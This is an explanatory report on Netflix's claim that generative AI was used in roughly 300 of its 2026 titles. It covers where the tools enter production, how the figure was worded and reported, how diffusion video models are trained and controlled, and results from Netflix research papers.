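# Netflix's use of generative AI in about 300 productions in 2026

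## Where generative AI enters the making of a film or series

On 16 July 2026, Netflix told investors in its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* that roughly 300 of its titles that year had used generative AI. Sung Q Lee, Netflix's senior director of production for Asia-Pacific, gave about the same figure at the Busan film festival in South Korea on 10 October. Critics responded to both statements with complaints and calls for a boycott.

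Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large collections of examples and produces new images, video, sound or text. A title is one film or series in Netflix's catalogue. Netflix calls a production process that uses generative AI a "GenAI workflow". The term covers work "from concept and pre-visualization through post and delivery", which is nearly everything from the first sketch to the finished file.

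### Generative AI, computer graphics and recommendation software

Many films used computer-made images long before generative AI. In conventional computer graphics, an artist decides what is in a scene, such as a street, builds a three-dimensional model of it, paints its surfaces and places lights around it. The computer then calculates how the scene would look through a camera. If a supervisor wants a window two metres further left, someone moves it and runs the calculation again, and the rest of the street stays as it was.

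An artist gives a generative model a text description, a picture or filmed footage, and the model produces an image from patterns it has learned. Nobody has modelled the objects in the image separately, so if the artist asks for a different window on a brick building, the bricks may change too.

A production with little money can create a stadium crowd by filming a few dozen extras several times in different seats and layering the takes together. One with more money can use crowd-simulation software, which fills the scene with digital figures that artists have costumed and animated. CASI, a University of Pennsylvania centre for the study of India, describes such figures in recent Indian films, such as the armoured soldiers flanking a swordfight in *Ponniyin Selvan* and the commandos watching a helicopter land in *Jawan*. Crowd simulation needs no generative AI, and it suited the pandemic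 years, when safety rules kept real extras apart. A generative model can instead produce the spectators directly as part of the picture. Viewers often cannot tell which of the three methods was used.

Recommendation software is also distinct from generative AI. Netflix wrote in its *Q3 25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) that machine learning had powered its title recommendations for many years. This older software predicts what a member may want to watch next and ranks existing titles. The distinction is less clear now that Netflix also uses large language models, the kind of generative AI that produces text, to help members find things. But Netflix reports that work separately from production, so using AI to help members find a series does not place it among the 300.

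A single scene can also combine several techniques. *Happy Gilmore 2*, a 2025 comedy, opens with a flashback that needed younger-looking characters. According to Netflix, the filmmakers combined generative AI with other machine learning and with volumetric capture, which records a performer from many sides at once to produce a three-dimensional likeness. This mix would make it hard to say how much of those faces came from generative AI.

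### From development to delivery

Lee told an audience in Busan that productions use AI in pre-visualisation, production design, set dressing, editing and visual effects, according to The A.V. Club's *You've already ingested AI-generated content, boasts Netflix exec* (2026). These jobs come at different points in making a film or series, a process that usually has five stages.

Generative AI first enters a production during development, when the makers settle the story and the general look. Production designers and concept artists traditionally collect photographs into a mood board and draw sketches from it. A generative model can now produce reference images on request. Broadcast, a British trade magazine, reported that Netflix accepts generated mood boards and reference images as long as the production tells the company about them. *CinemaWorld* (2026), a paper on augmented reality for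 people watching films, lists scriptwriting and storyboarding among the jobs for which filmmakers have recently adopted generative AI.

Next comes pre-visualisation, the making of rough images or animation before filming to help a crew plan shots, sets and camera moves. Specialist artists have usually done this by moving plain digital figures around plain digital rooms. *PrevizWhiz* (2026) describes a tool that uses the rough room to guide a generative model, which produces more finished-looking video. One filmmaker who tried it, a maker of small-scale short dramas, went further than planning. His first choice was to generate everything and shoot nothing. His second was to convert a 3D scene, and his last was to shoot live action for whatever the simpler methods could not do. He thought this could help small teams make work they could not otherwise afford. Netflix does not currently make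 its large series this way, as the staffing of one such series, described below, shows.

During filming, an actor in front of a green screen has to imagine the scene, which visual effects artists add months later. In the Argentine science fiction series *The Eternaut*, lead actor Ricardo Darín performed to an AI-generated video instead, according to the MARS Magazine newsletter article *This is the AI-generated scene from Netflix*.

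The larger effect on shooting may come from what crews decide not to film. *Hybrid Cinematography* (2026) examines "generative reshooting", in which a model alters a shot after filming, for instance by giving it a different camera move. The model may have to fill in parts of the scene that no camera recorded, and it can fill them in wrongly, which researchers call hallucination. Filmmakers in the study said that crews on tight schedules already move on and hope post-production will fix the defects. Reshooting lets post-production fix more, so crews might record less. The paper proposes an on-set preview that marks the areas the model would have to fill in without footage. The preview uses a fast approximation of the model because the full computation takes too long to run between takes. With the preview, filmmakers worried less about getting one perfect take and more about recording enough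 of the scene. They felt comfortable with the tool partly because they still made the judgements themselves.

In animation, artists draw or model everything a camera would otherwise record, so a generated picture can directly replace a drawn one. According to Cartoon Brew, a trade site for animators, Netflix Japan used generated backgrounds in a short film, *Dog and Boy*, in January 2023, citing a labour shortage in the anime industry.

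Netflix places "the largest concentration" of its generative AI work in post-production, which covers editing, visual effects, sound and colour after filming. Some of this work is routine correction of mismatches between takes, such as a change in light over an hour or a glass that is full in one take and half empty in the next. In March 2026 Netflix bought InterPositive, a company founded by the actor Ben Affleck, whose software automates colour grading, relighting and continuity fixes. The Express Tribune's *Between a bot and a hard place* says that artists in India, South Korea, the Philippines and Latin America have been doing this work frame by frame.

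Netflix emphasizes post-production, but *The Limits of Disruption*, an academic article that drew on interviews with visual effects practitioners and on news coverage from the first half of 2025, found that practitioners valued AI mainly for early ideas and quick prototypes. For "final-pixel" work, meaning images good enough to go on the screen, they could not rely on getting the same result twice or on keeping details consistent from shot to shot, and there was also legal risk. The difference is probably partly due to timing, since the article's evidence is about a year older than Netflix's letter and the tools have improved quickly. Netflix was also writing to investors, who like to hear that new technology is in use. But the two accounts can both be true, because post-production is a very broad stage, and a production can use generative AI there every day to patch small areas of filmed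 shots without generating a whole shot.

The last stage is delivery, when the production hands over the finished film or episode and others prepare it for audiences abroad. Translators and voice actors have always had to fit dubbed lines to the original actor's mouth movements, but software from Flawless AI changes the mouth movements to fit the dubbed lines. (*CinemaWorld* classes this as post-production; the stages are not strictly separated.) Netflix also uses generative AI to adapt promotional material into other languages, which is work for designers and translators. In 2025 it listed this use as an improvement for members, not as a production tool, so a title may well not count among the 300 if a generated poster is its only use of generative AI.

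### Who does the work

Netflix does only part of this work itself. It licenses some titles, buying the right to show a film or series that belongs to someone else, and commissions others, paying a production company to make something new. Its help pages for suppliers distinguish the outside partners that dub commissioned titles from those that prepare files for firms licensing titles to Netflix. The difference matters for generative AI because a licensed film may have gone through every stage above before Netflix was involved.

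The production company, in turn, hires visual effects (VFX) firms. Visual effects are images that artists create or alter by computer and combine with filmed footage. The firms bid for the work, and their offers often include a tax rebate from their home country. Jeff Shapiro, a Netflix executive responsible for VFX resources, says in VFX Voice's *Doing the Bidding of Visual Effects* that a title's complexity and budget are key variables in choosing a firm. The winning firm receives the filmed shots, works on them and sends versions back. Under Netflix's *VFX Best Practices*, the editors specify a format for lightweight copies so that they can put an unfinished effect into their cut and see whether the scene works.

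*Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri*, a five-episode drama about Brazil's 1970 World Cup team, is one of three productions that Netflix named in July as using generative AI, and it shows how many people such a production can involve. Netflix made it with O2 Filmes (*Rodrigo Santoro, Bruno Mazzeo, and Lucas Agrícola Will Star in 'Brasil 70'*). According to Netflix's *Made in Brazil* (2026), 3,000 people and 1,200 local vendors worked on it in Brazil and Mexico. Frei (2026), in *Brazil 70*, lists five VFX houses: Picma Creative Post, FOLKS, o2poste, NetFX and Eyeline. Craig Wentworth supervised the effects for the whole production.

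Netflix attributes the growth of generative AI to its "creative partners", a fair description of the people who handle most of the material. A designer at the production company might use it, or a compositor (the artist who combines filmed and computer-made layers into one shot) at a firm several subcontracts removed from Netflix. Netflix wrote its guidance on generative AI with this in mind. TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* reports that the guidance also covers partner vendors.

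A partner may decide to use generative AI on a shot, but Netflix may own the tool, and sometimes the firm doing the work too. Two of the five effects houses on *Brasil 70* belong to Netflix. Eyeline is its VFX and technology company, and NetFX is an in-house platform that matches artists with productions, according to Eyeline's job advertisement *VFX Producer*. Netflix had also bought another effects company, Scanline, which it merged with Eyeline in 2025, Cartoon Brew reported. It bought InterPositive to give "our creators" a broader set of generative tools, according to its *Q1 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026).

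### A sketch and a crowd

Before filming the 2025 Spanish series *Billionaires' Bunker*, its producers used several generative tools to explore wardrobe and set designs, according to Netflix. A designer doing this might look at thirty versions of an underground living room in an afternoon and choose one. Carpenters then build the room and the crew films it, so no generated image appears in the series. The chosen image still has some influence on what viewers see, as a magazine cutting on a mood board would.

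In *Brasil 70*, by contrast, the digital crowds appear in the finished episodes. The drama needed full stadiums from 1970, and *Eyeline Studios Reveals the Invisible VFX Behind Netflix’s Brazil 70* (Frei, 2026) describes a featurette in which Eyeline's artists explain how they built the stadiums and animated the crowds. It is less clear how many of the spectators were made with generative AI. Frei does not separate generated figures from conventional ones, and Netflix lists "enhanced crowds", battle sequences and establishing shots as examples from three titles without saying which effects belong to which title. The enhanced crowds most likely come from *Brasil 70* because it is a football series, but this is an inference.

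*Billionaires' Bunker* came out too early to count towards the 2026 figure. A series that used generative AI in the same way this year could count, as *Brasil 70* does, because Netflix includes concept work and pre-visualisation in its description and sets no minimum amount of use. Many uses fall between these two. Cartoon Brew mentions incidental posters and signs among those that Netflix's guidance treats as low-risk. A generated poster on the back wall of a café, for example, appears on screen, but only briefly and in the background.

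## What Netflix said in July and October, and what the number counts

The figure of 300 comes from a single sentence in the July letter, in a passage about technology. Netflix (2026) told shareholders that in 2026 "GenAI workflows have been used in roughly 300 of our titles", and that post-production had "the largest concentration of work". It also described gains in quality, speed and cost, and gave three examples: *Glory* from India, *Brasil 70* and the US documentary series *The American Experiment*.

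"Roughly 300" is a rounded figure, so the real count could be 285 or 315. "In 2026" refers to when the tools were used, not when the production was released. Taken literally, the count includes a series whose designers generated concept art this spring, even if it won't be released until 2028, but excludes a film released in February whose generated shots were finished in December 2025.

"Largest concentration" is also weaker than "most". If post-production had 35% of the work and none of the other four stages had more than 20%, post-production would have the largest concentration even though almost two-thirds of the work happened elsewhere. The phrase also describes work, not titles, and Netflix did not say whether it measures work in hours, shots or money. Most of the 300 titles may well have used generative AI in post-production, but that does not follow from the letter.

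In a footnote to the same letter, Netflix defined a "view" as hours viewed in the 91 days after each episode's release, divided by running time, but it did not define a GenAI workflow or a title.

### The earnings call

Netflix's executives answered analysts' questions by video the same afternoon. Sean Diffley of Morgan Stanley asked about the purchase of InterPositive, and whether savings would reduce the $20 billion in cash that Netflix spends on content or go into more content and better pay for talent.

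According to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Netflix, Inc. FQ2 2026 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026), co-chief executive Ted Sarandos replied that it was early days for InterPositive, but that generative AI was starting to have an impact across "hundreds of our productions". He said Netflix also has Eyeline and an animation lab, then repeated the letter's figure of roughly 300 titles. Because Netflix has these other units, the figure is not a count of productions using InterPositive.

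However, he left out "in 2026", so someone who heard the call without reading the letter could reasonably have taken 300 as the total to date.

Netflix wrote in its letter that "in some cases" productions would have had to leave out key shots without generative AI. Sarandos said this of "many of the cases", and explained that the productions could not have afforded the shots or finished them in time. He had just been talking about crowds and battle scenes, so he may have meant many of the complicated sequences rather than many of the 300 titles.

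He also listed some current uses: set references, pre-visualisation, VFX, preparing sequences and planning shots. Most of these are planning jobs, which suggests that much of the work happens outside post-production, though the list doesn't show how common each use is.

Sarandos said that Netflix would probably put the savings into more content. Earlier in the call, he had forecast that content expense would rise by about 10% this year. He did not address the part of the question about pay.

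Fortune's *Netflix made 17 minutes of a documentary twice as fast* (2026) reported that investors seemed to be losing patience with Netflix. Revenue growth had slowed from 16% in the first quarter to 13% in the second, with 12% forecast for the third, and the shares fell as much as 9% after hours. Counting every title with any use of generative AI gives the largest number, and a company in that position had little reason to choose a narrower definition. There is no evidence that Netflix inflated the figure.

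### How the wording changed in the press

TVBEurope's *Netflix reveals GenAI used on 300 titles this year* kept "roughly" in the text but dropped it from the headline, which is a minor loss. Fortune dropped the word from the article itself. It also said "the bulk" of the use was in post-production, a stronger claim than Netflix made. Netflix had written that productions would have had to leave out key shots, but Fortune wrote that they would have had to scale the shots back.

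Netflix's statements don't support the figure "over 300". Netflix wrote "roughly" in its letter, Sarandos also said "roughly", and Lee said "about" in October. Either word would fit a true count of 290.

Omitting the year is more misleading than omitting "roughly", because 300 productions in half a year would be much heavier use of generative AI than 300 since Netflix began using it. The October coverage did not clearly distinguish the two.

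### The panel in Busan

Lee spoke at Creative Asia, a programme for new filmmakers that Netflix runs with film festivals in the region. Netflix's *Creative Asia Returns to BIFF*, a press release from September, lists the venue as a Dongseo University campus. Netflix co-hosted the AI panel with the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American studios. The other speakers were Kimball Thurston, chief technology officer of the effects company Wētā FX, and Kang Yun-sung, a Korean director who had already made a film with AI, *Run to the West*. The panel was titled "AI in Filmmaking: New Tools, New Possibilities", so a hostile discussion was unlikely.

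Many readers got the number second-hand. The A.V. Club took it from The Hollywood Reporter and quoted only the words "about 300" from Lee on this point. Its writer supplied the rest of the sentence, in which about 300 Netflix offerings had "already beamed their way onto the streamer in the past few years".

In a longer quotation in The A.V. Club, Lee named five ways productions use AI. Three of them, pre-visualisation, production design and set dressing, come before filming and do not necessarily put a generated image in the finished work.

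The A.V. Club headlined its article "You've already ingested AI-generated content, boasts Netflix exec", but the article does not quote Lee saying anything like that. The headline's claim is probably true of anyone who watches a lot of Netflix, since *Brasil 70* and a few other productions have generated material on screen. However, Lee's list does not show that all 300 titles have any.

According to the A.V. Club, Lee and Kang also suggested that attitudes differ between East and West, and that the objections come mainly from Hollywood. The article doesn't quote Lee directly on this, so it is hard to know how strong his claim was.

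### Whether the July and October figures agree

In July, Netflix's count of about 300 productions covered 2026, but in October it covered several years, if the A.V. Club's wording is right. Both could be true only if nearly all of Netflix's use of generative AI took place in 2026. Netflix had already used it in *Dog and Boy* in 2023 and in *Happy Gilmore 2* and *Billionaires' Bunker* in 2025. Both counts could still be about 300 if there were only a handful of earlier titles like these, but not if there were a hundred.

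The number should also have grown by the time of the Busan panel. Netflix reached 300 titles in the 197 days from 1 January to 16 July, or about 1.5 a day. At that rate, it would have added about 130 more in the 86 days before the panel, for a total of about 430. Netflix had told shareholders that use was "scaling quickly", which would make the total higher still.

Lee was most likely repeating the July figure. His panel took place ten days before Netflix's next quarterly results, when an executive of a listed company has good reason to stick to a number that is already public. If he was repeating it, "past few years" is probably a slip in the retelling, and his October remark adds no new information about the number of titles.

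The count may have stayed the same for other reasons. Each title counts once, no matter how much its makers use the tools. If a series generated concept art in February and then two hundred background extensions in August, its use would have grown a great deal without changing the count. Netflix may also have counted its whole slate for the year in July, including series still in production, which would have left fewer titles to add later. Neither possibility explains why the A.V. Club wrote "past few years", but both mean that use could have grown even if the count didn't.

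Netflix could have updated the figure when it published its third-quarter results on 20 October. *Netflix Warns of Disappointing Q4 Revenue As Growth Questions Remain* (Manfredi, 2026) led with a revenue forecast at the lower end of the earlier range, and noted that Netflix had just laid off 6% of its staff and fired its content chief and film chief. *Netflix content shake-up and Q3 2026 results* (Stout) covered both the new shareholder letter and the call, but gave no new count of titles made with generative AI. This is only weak evidence that Netflix didn't provide one, because Stout's article is short, and slowing growth and the departure of two senior executives were bigger news.

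### What Netflix has not disclosed

Netflix named three productions in the July letter, or about 1% of the total. Lee gave no list in Busan, as the A.V. Club pointed out. Nobody outside Netflix can check the figure, or even a sample of it, without a list of the productions. A reporter who had one could call the effects companies in the credits and ask what they had done.

The documentary *The American Experiment* has 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage and counts as one production. Because there is no minimum amount of use, a cookery show might also count as one if its designer generated a single picture of a kitchen and then discarded it. The letter doesn't show whether the 300 are mainly titles like the documentary or mainly titles like the cookery show.

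Viewers would probably most like to know how many of the 300 productions used generative AI on screen and how many used it only for planning. The emphasis on post-production suggests that a fair number have something generated or altered in the picture. But some material generated in post-production never reaches the screen. For example, an editor waiting for an effect may generate a rough version to judge the timing of a scene, and the effects company later replaces it. Netflix could clear this up by publishing one number for any use and another for use in the final deliverable (the finished film or episode).

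Netflix also didn't say how many of the works had been released. The letter's three examples are all finished sequences, but its description of the work begins with "concept", and many titles at that stage are a year or more from release. The A.V. Club therefore went further than the July letter when it referred to offerings that have already arrived on the service.

It is also unclear whether "our titles" means only the works Netflix makes or commissions, or includes licensed ones. Netflix's wording in the letter supports both readings. It used "our top titles" for its weekly Top 10 lists, which rank what members watch regardless of who made it, but it called *Secret Story*, a programme it carries under a deal with the French broadcaster TF1, "a TF1 title". The 300 are probably works that Netflix makes or commissions, because Netflix attributed the use to its "creative partners", Sarandos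 spoke of "our productions", and Netflix would often have no way of knowing how another company made a film that it later licensed.

In the letter, Netflix included the fifth season of *Rosario Tijeras*, a Mexican drama, in a list of popular titles, which suggests that a season can be a title in its own right. If Netflix also counts seasons separately in the 300, the number of different series and films is smaller than 300. *Rosario Tijeras* is also part licensed and part original, since Sarandos told analysts that Netflix had licensed the first three seasons from TV Azteca and then produced later ones itself.

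It is also unclear how Netflix collected the figure. The company produces series and films in more than 50 countries, through many companies and their subcontractors. If it added up what productions reported, it would have missed artists who used a tool without telling anyone, so the count might be too low even under a very broad definition of use.

### 300 out of how many titles

Netflix gave no total number of titles in July, which makes it hard to judge whether 300 is a lot. Two older counts give a rough range. The trade paper Variety counted 371 new Netflix originals (series or films that Netflix presents as its own) in 2019. Netflix's first viewing report, published in December 2023, covered more than 18,000 titles.

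The viewing report, *What We Watched*, shows how many hours members spent watching each title in a given period. It includes both licensed works and originals, and lists each season of a series separately.

| What 300 is a share of | Titles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New originals in 2019, by Variety's count | 371 | 81% |
| New originals in a year, if there were 600 | 600 | 50% |
| New originals in a year, if there were 1,000 | 1,000 | 30% |
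| Titles in Netflix's first viewing report | 18,000 | 1.7% |

The rows for 600 and 1,000 are assumptions that show how the share changes if Netflix now releases more than it did in 2019 or counts seasons separately. Even in those rows, the share of originals is many times the share of the viewing report.

The 18,000 titles in the viewing report include many old films and series, such as licensed sitcoms from the 1990s, which nobody can have made with generative AI. Adding another thousand old films to the service would lower the share without changing how new series are made. New originals are a much better comparison for judging how common generative AI has become in Netflix's productions, though still a flawed one, since some of the 300 may be licensed or may not come out for years.

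The comparison is harder because Netflix reached 300 by the middle of July, when 54% of the year had passed. If it releases 600 originals a year at an even pace, about 324 had come out by then, and 300 would be 93% of them. At Variety's figure for 2019, only about 200 would have come out, fewer than the 300 that supposedly used generative AI.

A share of 93% is hard to believe because Netflix's output includes stand-up specials and reality shows, many of which have little need for concept art or effects. It is still possible if a single generated mood board is enough to count. More likely, many of the 300 had not yet come out in July. Or the output may be well above 600, perhaps because Netflix counts each season separately.

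The chance that a programme a subscriber watches tonight is one of the 300 depends on what people watch, which neither kind of share measures. On the July call, co-chief executive Greg Peters gave an example of how much shares of budget and viewing can differ. Live events take about 5% of Netflix's content budget and account for about 1% of viewing hours, while children's and family animation series take about the same share of the budget and account for 8% of the hours.

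The same could be true of the 300. Members watched more than 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026, and new series and films with large audiences account for a much larger share of those hours than of Netflix's titles. The 300 could account for well over 1.7% of viewing if they include many of Netflix's biggest releases, or less than 1.7% if they are mostly small local productions on tight budgets or unreleased titles.

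Netflix will publish its next viewing report in the first quarter of 2027, when the report becomes annual. It will give the hours viewed for each title, so anyone with a list of the 300 productions could add up their hours.

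## How a generated shot is made

Most video generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a clip remains. The clip is usually one layer in a shot that also contains filmed footage. Artists guide the model before it generates the clip and repair the clip afterwards.

### From noise to video

A diffusion model learns from a large collection of clips, most of them paired with captions. Two seconds of video at 1280 × 720 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel, is about 135 million numbers, so a separate network, the encoder, compresses each clip into a much smaller set of numbers called latents. A common design shrinks each side of the picture eightfold and merges about four frames into one. A matching decoder turns latents back into frames, with some loss of fine detail.

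*VideoMaMa++* (2026) uses this sequence for a compositor's task: making a matte, a grey-scale map of which parts of the picture belong to the foreground. The encoder compresses the footage, the software adds a block of random noise, a large network predicts the matte from both, and the decoder turns that prediction into frames.

In ordinary training, the software mixes a clean clip with random noise in a random proportion. The network receives the mixture and has to predict the difference between the clip and the noise. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vista4D*, a paper from Eyeline and Netflix about changing a camera's path after filming, train their model in this way. With all the guidance gathered into one symbol, *c*, their objective is:

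$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| f_\theta(X_t, c, t) - (X - \epsilon) \right\|$$

- *X* is the clean clip in compressed form.
- *ε* is the noise, a block of random numbers the same size as *X*.
- *t* is the share of the clean clip in the mixture, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise).
- *X<sub>t</sub>* is the mixture itself.
- *c* is the guidance, such as a caption, a picture or filmed footage.
- *f<sub>θ</sub>* is the network, and *θ* stands for its adjustable weights, often billions of them.
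- The double bars measure the gap between the network's prediction and the right answer, *X* − *ε*. That gap is the loss, *L*.

Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small over a huge number of clips, with new noise and a new *t* each time.

Suppose one number in the clean clip is 0.8 and the noise at that spot is −0.4. The right answer is the clip minus the noise, which is 1.2. At *t* = 0.25, the mixture is a quarter clip and three-quarters noise, which gives −0.1. Adding the remaining three-quarters of 1.2 brings it back to the clean value of 0.8.

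To generate a new clip, the software starts from pure noise rather than a noisy copy of an existing video. It changes the noise slightly in the direction the network predicts and repeats this, often for a few dozen steps. A single big step would produce a blur, because pure noise is compatible with almost any video and the prediction with the smallest average error is a blend of them all. The early steps set the layout and the later ones add detail.

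A second network turns the words of the prompt into numbers, *c*, which the main network takes in at every step. Pictures and footage can enter in much the same way. The same prompt with different starting noise gives a different video.

### Why a text prompt is rarely enough

"A packed football stadium in 1970, afternoon sun" could describe an enormous number of videos, but a production needs one that fits between two shots it already has. If the camera pans left in the filmed footage, the generated stands have to move past at exactly the same speed, with the perspective of the same lens. The direction of the sunlight has to match the players' shadows. Grain, focus and resolution have to match the footage, and a banner in the tenth row should still be there when the film cuts back to it twenty seconds later.

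Words can't specify most of the details of a shot. When Yuan, Cheng and colleagues asked an editing model called Ditto to change a background to a winding coastal highway in California, it changed the entire scene (*Toward More Controllable AI Video Editing*, Netflix's technology blog, 2026). *VOID* (Motamed, Harvey and colleagues, 2026), a paper on removing objects from video, states that a text prompt often cannot specify every effect of an edit.

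Some newer tools let people control a video directly instead of describing what they want in words. Adobe Research's *MotionStream demonstrates real-time control in AI video creation* (2026) presents an experimental system in which a user moves objects with a cursor and changes the camera angle with sliders while the video is being generated. This is useful for trying out ideas, but to match a filmed shot, artists need to give the tool information from the shot itself.

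### Reference frames, depth, masks and fine-tuning

The simplest way to control a shot is to give the model an approved still as the first frame. This settles the costumes, colours and faces at the start of the clip, though they can drift later. *VACE* (Jiang, 2025) describes a model that accepts and can combine reference frames, pictures of a particular subject, depth, poses and masks. For example, a reference frame might set a character's look while a sequence of poses sets the movement. Lin and colleagues also add pictures of the set from other angles, so the model has less to make up in areas the main camera didn't film.

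Depth maps, which record how far away each pixel is, give much tighter control over the camera. Vista4D estimates the depth and the camera position in every frame, then turns the footage into a cloud of coloured points in space. The artist draws a new camera path, and the software renders the points as seen along that path, leaving holes wherever the original camera saw nothing. The diffusion model uses this rendering and the original footage to fill the holes and repair the distortions. Points on objects that don't move stay in the cloud for the whole clip, so the model can still use a wall visible only in the first frame when it generates the fortieth. The artist can also check the camera move in the point cloud before generating anything.

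A mask marks which parts of the picture may change. The masks in VOID have four shades: one for the object to remove, one for other areas its removal affects, one for where those two overlap, and one for everything that should stay the same. The overlap matters when, say, an editor removes a child who is catching a ball, because the ball should now fall through the space where the child was. Motamed and colleagues also trained a version with simpler masks that left the model free to change anything. That version's average quality score was 23.4 out of 30, compared with 26.1 for the four-shade version, and its score for clean backgrounds was 3.0 out of 5, compared with 4.1.

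But a mask only guides the model, which can still alter pixels it was supposed to leave alone if it regenerates the whole frame. *Vera*, another Netflix paper (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), addresses this with a method that generates the new element as a separate layer with its own matte. Ordinary compositing then places the layer over the original footage, which stays unchanged wherever the matte is empty.

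Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing the training described above on a smaller, more specific set of clips. Lin and colleagues started from Wan2.1, a public model with 14 billion weights, and updated only some of its layers. They ran 30,000 training steps at low resolution and another 300 at 1280 × 720.

A production could also fine-tune a model on its own footage, within the limits Netflix sets on such training. After training on a few hours of footage of the same sets, costumes and lenses, the model should produce stands that look like the ones in this stadium. However, a model fine-tuned on too little footage can copy it, and artists still need the other controls to set where the camera goes and when the crowd stands up.

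### From 50 extras to a full stadium

A hypothetical six-second shot shows how these controls fit together. A striker scores, and the camera pans up to a full stand.

The crew films the striker with 50 extras in one block of an otherwise empty stand. Effects artists call this footage the plate. Someone also photographs the empty seats and notes the lens and the position of the sun. An artist then reconstructs the camera's movement from the plate and builds a rough 3D model of the stadium with a plain figure in every seat. The computer renders a depth map of the model for each frame. Another artist makes mattes of the striker and the extras so that they can stay as filmed.

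To set the look of the crowd, the artist then generates a few dozen stills from one frame of the plate, using the real extras as the reference for clothes and hair. The effects supervisor picks one still, which goes into the video model with the depth maps and a mask that covers only the empty seats.

Six seconds of film is 144 frames. A model that makes 49 frames at a time needs three clips, and each clip after the first starts from the last frame of the one before. Any fault in that frame carries over into the next clip. The artist will probably run each clip several times with different noise and keep the best version.

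The clips' resolution may also be too low. A frame of 1280 × 720 has a ninth of the pixels of a 4K frame, so another program has to enlarge it and invent the missing detail. Distant faces are likely to look worst, because with eightfold compression, a head eight pixels wide takes up about one cell of the latents, which can hold little detail about the eyes and mouth.

The compositor then places the generated crowd over the empty seats, and puts the striker and the real extras in front of it. The matte sets how much of each layer shows at each pixel. At the edge of the striker's hair, a value of 0.25 makes the pixel one-quarter hair and three-quarters crowd. The compositor also matches the colours, softens whatever the lens would have left out of focus, and adds grain.

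The supervisor watches the shot at normal speed and then frame by frame. Two spectators may merge when they jump, or a flag may change colour halfway through a wave. The compositor can cover a small fault with a patch from a better frame, or replace a badly generated spectator with one of the 50 extras or a figure from conventional crowd software.

A note about timing is harder to address. If the director wants a generated crowd to jump half a second later, the artist may have to retime the whole layer or generate it again, which may change the spectators. In a crowd simulation, the artist can change a setting and keep the same people.

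### InterPositive, Eyeline and the animation lab

Netflix has three groups that work on this kind of tool, and it has published much more about one than about the other two.

According to TheWrap's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck’s AI Production Startup*, InterPositive's tools are meant to replace missing shots, correct lighting and enhance backgrounds, using a model trained on a production's dailies (the raw footage from each day of a shoot). No Film School's *Ben Affleck’s AI Startup Reportedly Cost Netflix $600 Million* also lists wire removal and reframing.

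Affleck describes the training slightly differently in Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*. He writes that his team filmed its own dataset on a soundstage and developed its first model from that work. The datasets and models were deliberately small and focused on filmmaking techniques rather than performances. The two accounts could both be true if the team trained a base model on the soundstage footage and then fine-tunes it on each production's dailies. That design would be sensible, but neither account describes it.

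No Film School also reported that InterPositive is not a generative AI company. This is hard to reconcile with Netflix calling the tools generative, and with replacing missing shots, which requires creating images that no camera recorded.

There is little public evidence of how well the software works. No Film School hadn't seen it in action when it covered the purchase. In S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Netflix, Inc. FQ1 2026 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026), Sarandos says that creators who had spent time with the tools were interested and that adoption was gaining momentum, but he gives no figures. Outsiders will have trouble testing the software because Netflix planned to offer the 16-person team's technology to its creative partners and had no plans to sell it (The Next Web, 2026).

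Eyeline turns filmed plates and recordings of actors and light into finished effects shots. Digital Production's *Netflix Merges Scanline and Eyeline* (2025) describes its volumetric capture stage and a dome of lights that reproduces real lighting conditions. The makers of *Wednesday* used the stage for a character played by Christopher Lloyd. Such recordings are useful in conventional effects, and they can also give a generative model precise guidance that a text prompt lacks.

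Eyeline generates shots at least partly with other companies' models. Its executive Kevin Baillie told TheWrap (2025) that Eyeline had tested most of the three big video models. He compared the work to that of a gourmet kitchen that buys its ingredients at the supermarket. He said Eyeline's advantage was in what it feeds the models, using a workflow it had refined over a couple of years.

Eyeline also has a research division, Eyeline Labs, which follows new papers and publishes some of its own. TheWrap's *Inside Netflix’s Bid to Supercharge Faster, More Efficient VFX Through Virtual Production* reports that Eyeline's tools already include one result, FlashDepth, a program that estimates depth in video in real time.

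The animation lab is the least documented of the three. In the July transcript from S&P Global Market Intelligence, Sarandos doesn't name it or say what it makes. He was probably referring to INKubator, an internal studio. In *Netflix’s new INKubator studio will produce animated shorts with AI*, Roettgers reports finding it through job listings for producers, software engineers and computer-graphics artists. A listing quoted by Cartoon Brew describes a studio built around generative AI that makes animated shorts and specials and hopes to reach "feature-quality content". Animation doesn't start from filmed footage, so the lab's inputs are presumably scripts, designs and drawings. The job listings describe plans and reveal little about how many of the 300 titles the lab worked on, if any.

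### How Netflix's researchers tested their models

The published papers contain the numbers that are missing for InterPositive. VOID, from Netflix and Sofia University's INSAIT institute, removes an object from a video along with its physical effects on its surroundings. For example, if an editor removes the middle tiles from a video of falling dominoes, the last tiles should stay upright.

To train the model, Motamed and colleagues simulated about 1,900 scenes of colliding and falling objects twice, once with one object present and once without it. They made about 4,500 more pairs from motion-capture recordings of people handling things. An editor clicks on the object to be removed, and an AI model that can interpret images marks the areas the removal would affect. The diffusion model then generates the new version.

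Objects that move in a new way often bend or stretch in this first attempt. When the software predicts a lot of new movement, it measures the motion in the first result, creates noise that moves along the same paths, and generates the clip again. Objects keep their shape better in the second version.

The researchers tested VOID against six other systems on 75 real videos. Twenty-five people each viewed five videos and chose the most realistic of the seven results for each one, making 125 choices in all. AI models also scored the results, including how plausible the physics was.

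| System | Times chosen, out of 125 | Physics score from Gemini 3 Pro, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| VOID | 81 | 3.66 |
| Runway Aleph | 23 | 2.61 |
| Generative Omnimatte | 14 | 2.30 |
| DiffuEraser | 5 | 1.48 |
| ROSE | 2 | 2.25 |
| MiniMax-Remover | 0 | 1.94 |
| ProPainter | 0 | 0.82 |

VOID won easily, but the test suited it, because many of the videos involved the kind of interaction it was built for and several of its rivals were built only to fill in backgrounds. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the judges, had also helped to draw VOID's masks. That probably didn't matter much, because GPT-5.2 gave VOID an even bigger lead over Runway, 3.19 to 1.85.

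For a film, the more serious problem is that even the best of seven results may be unusable. People preferred another system's version in about a third of cases, and a physics score of 3.66 out of 5 leaves plenty of room for visible mistakes.

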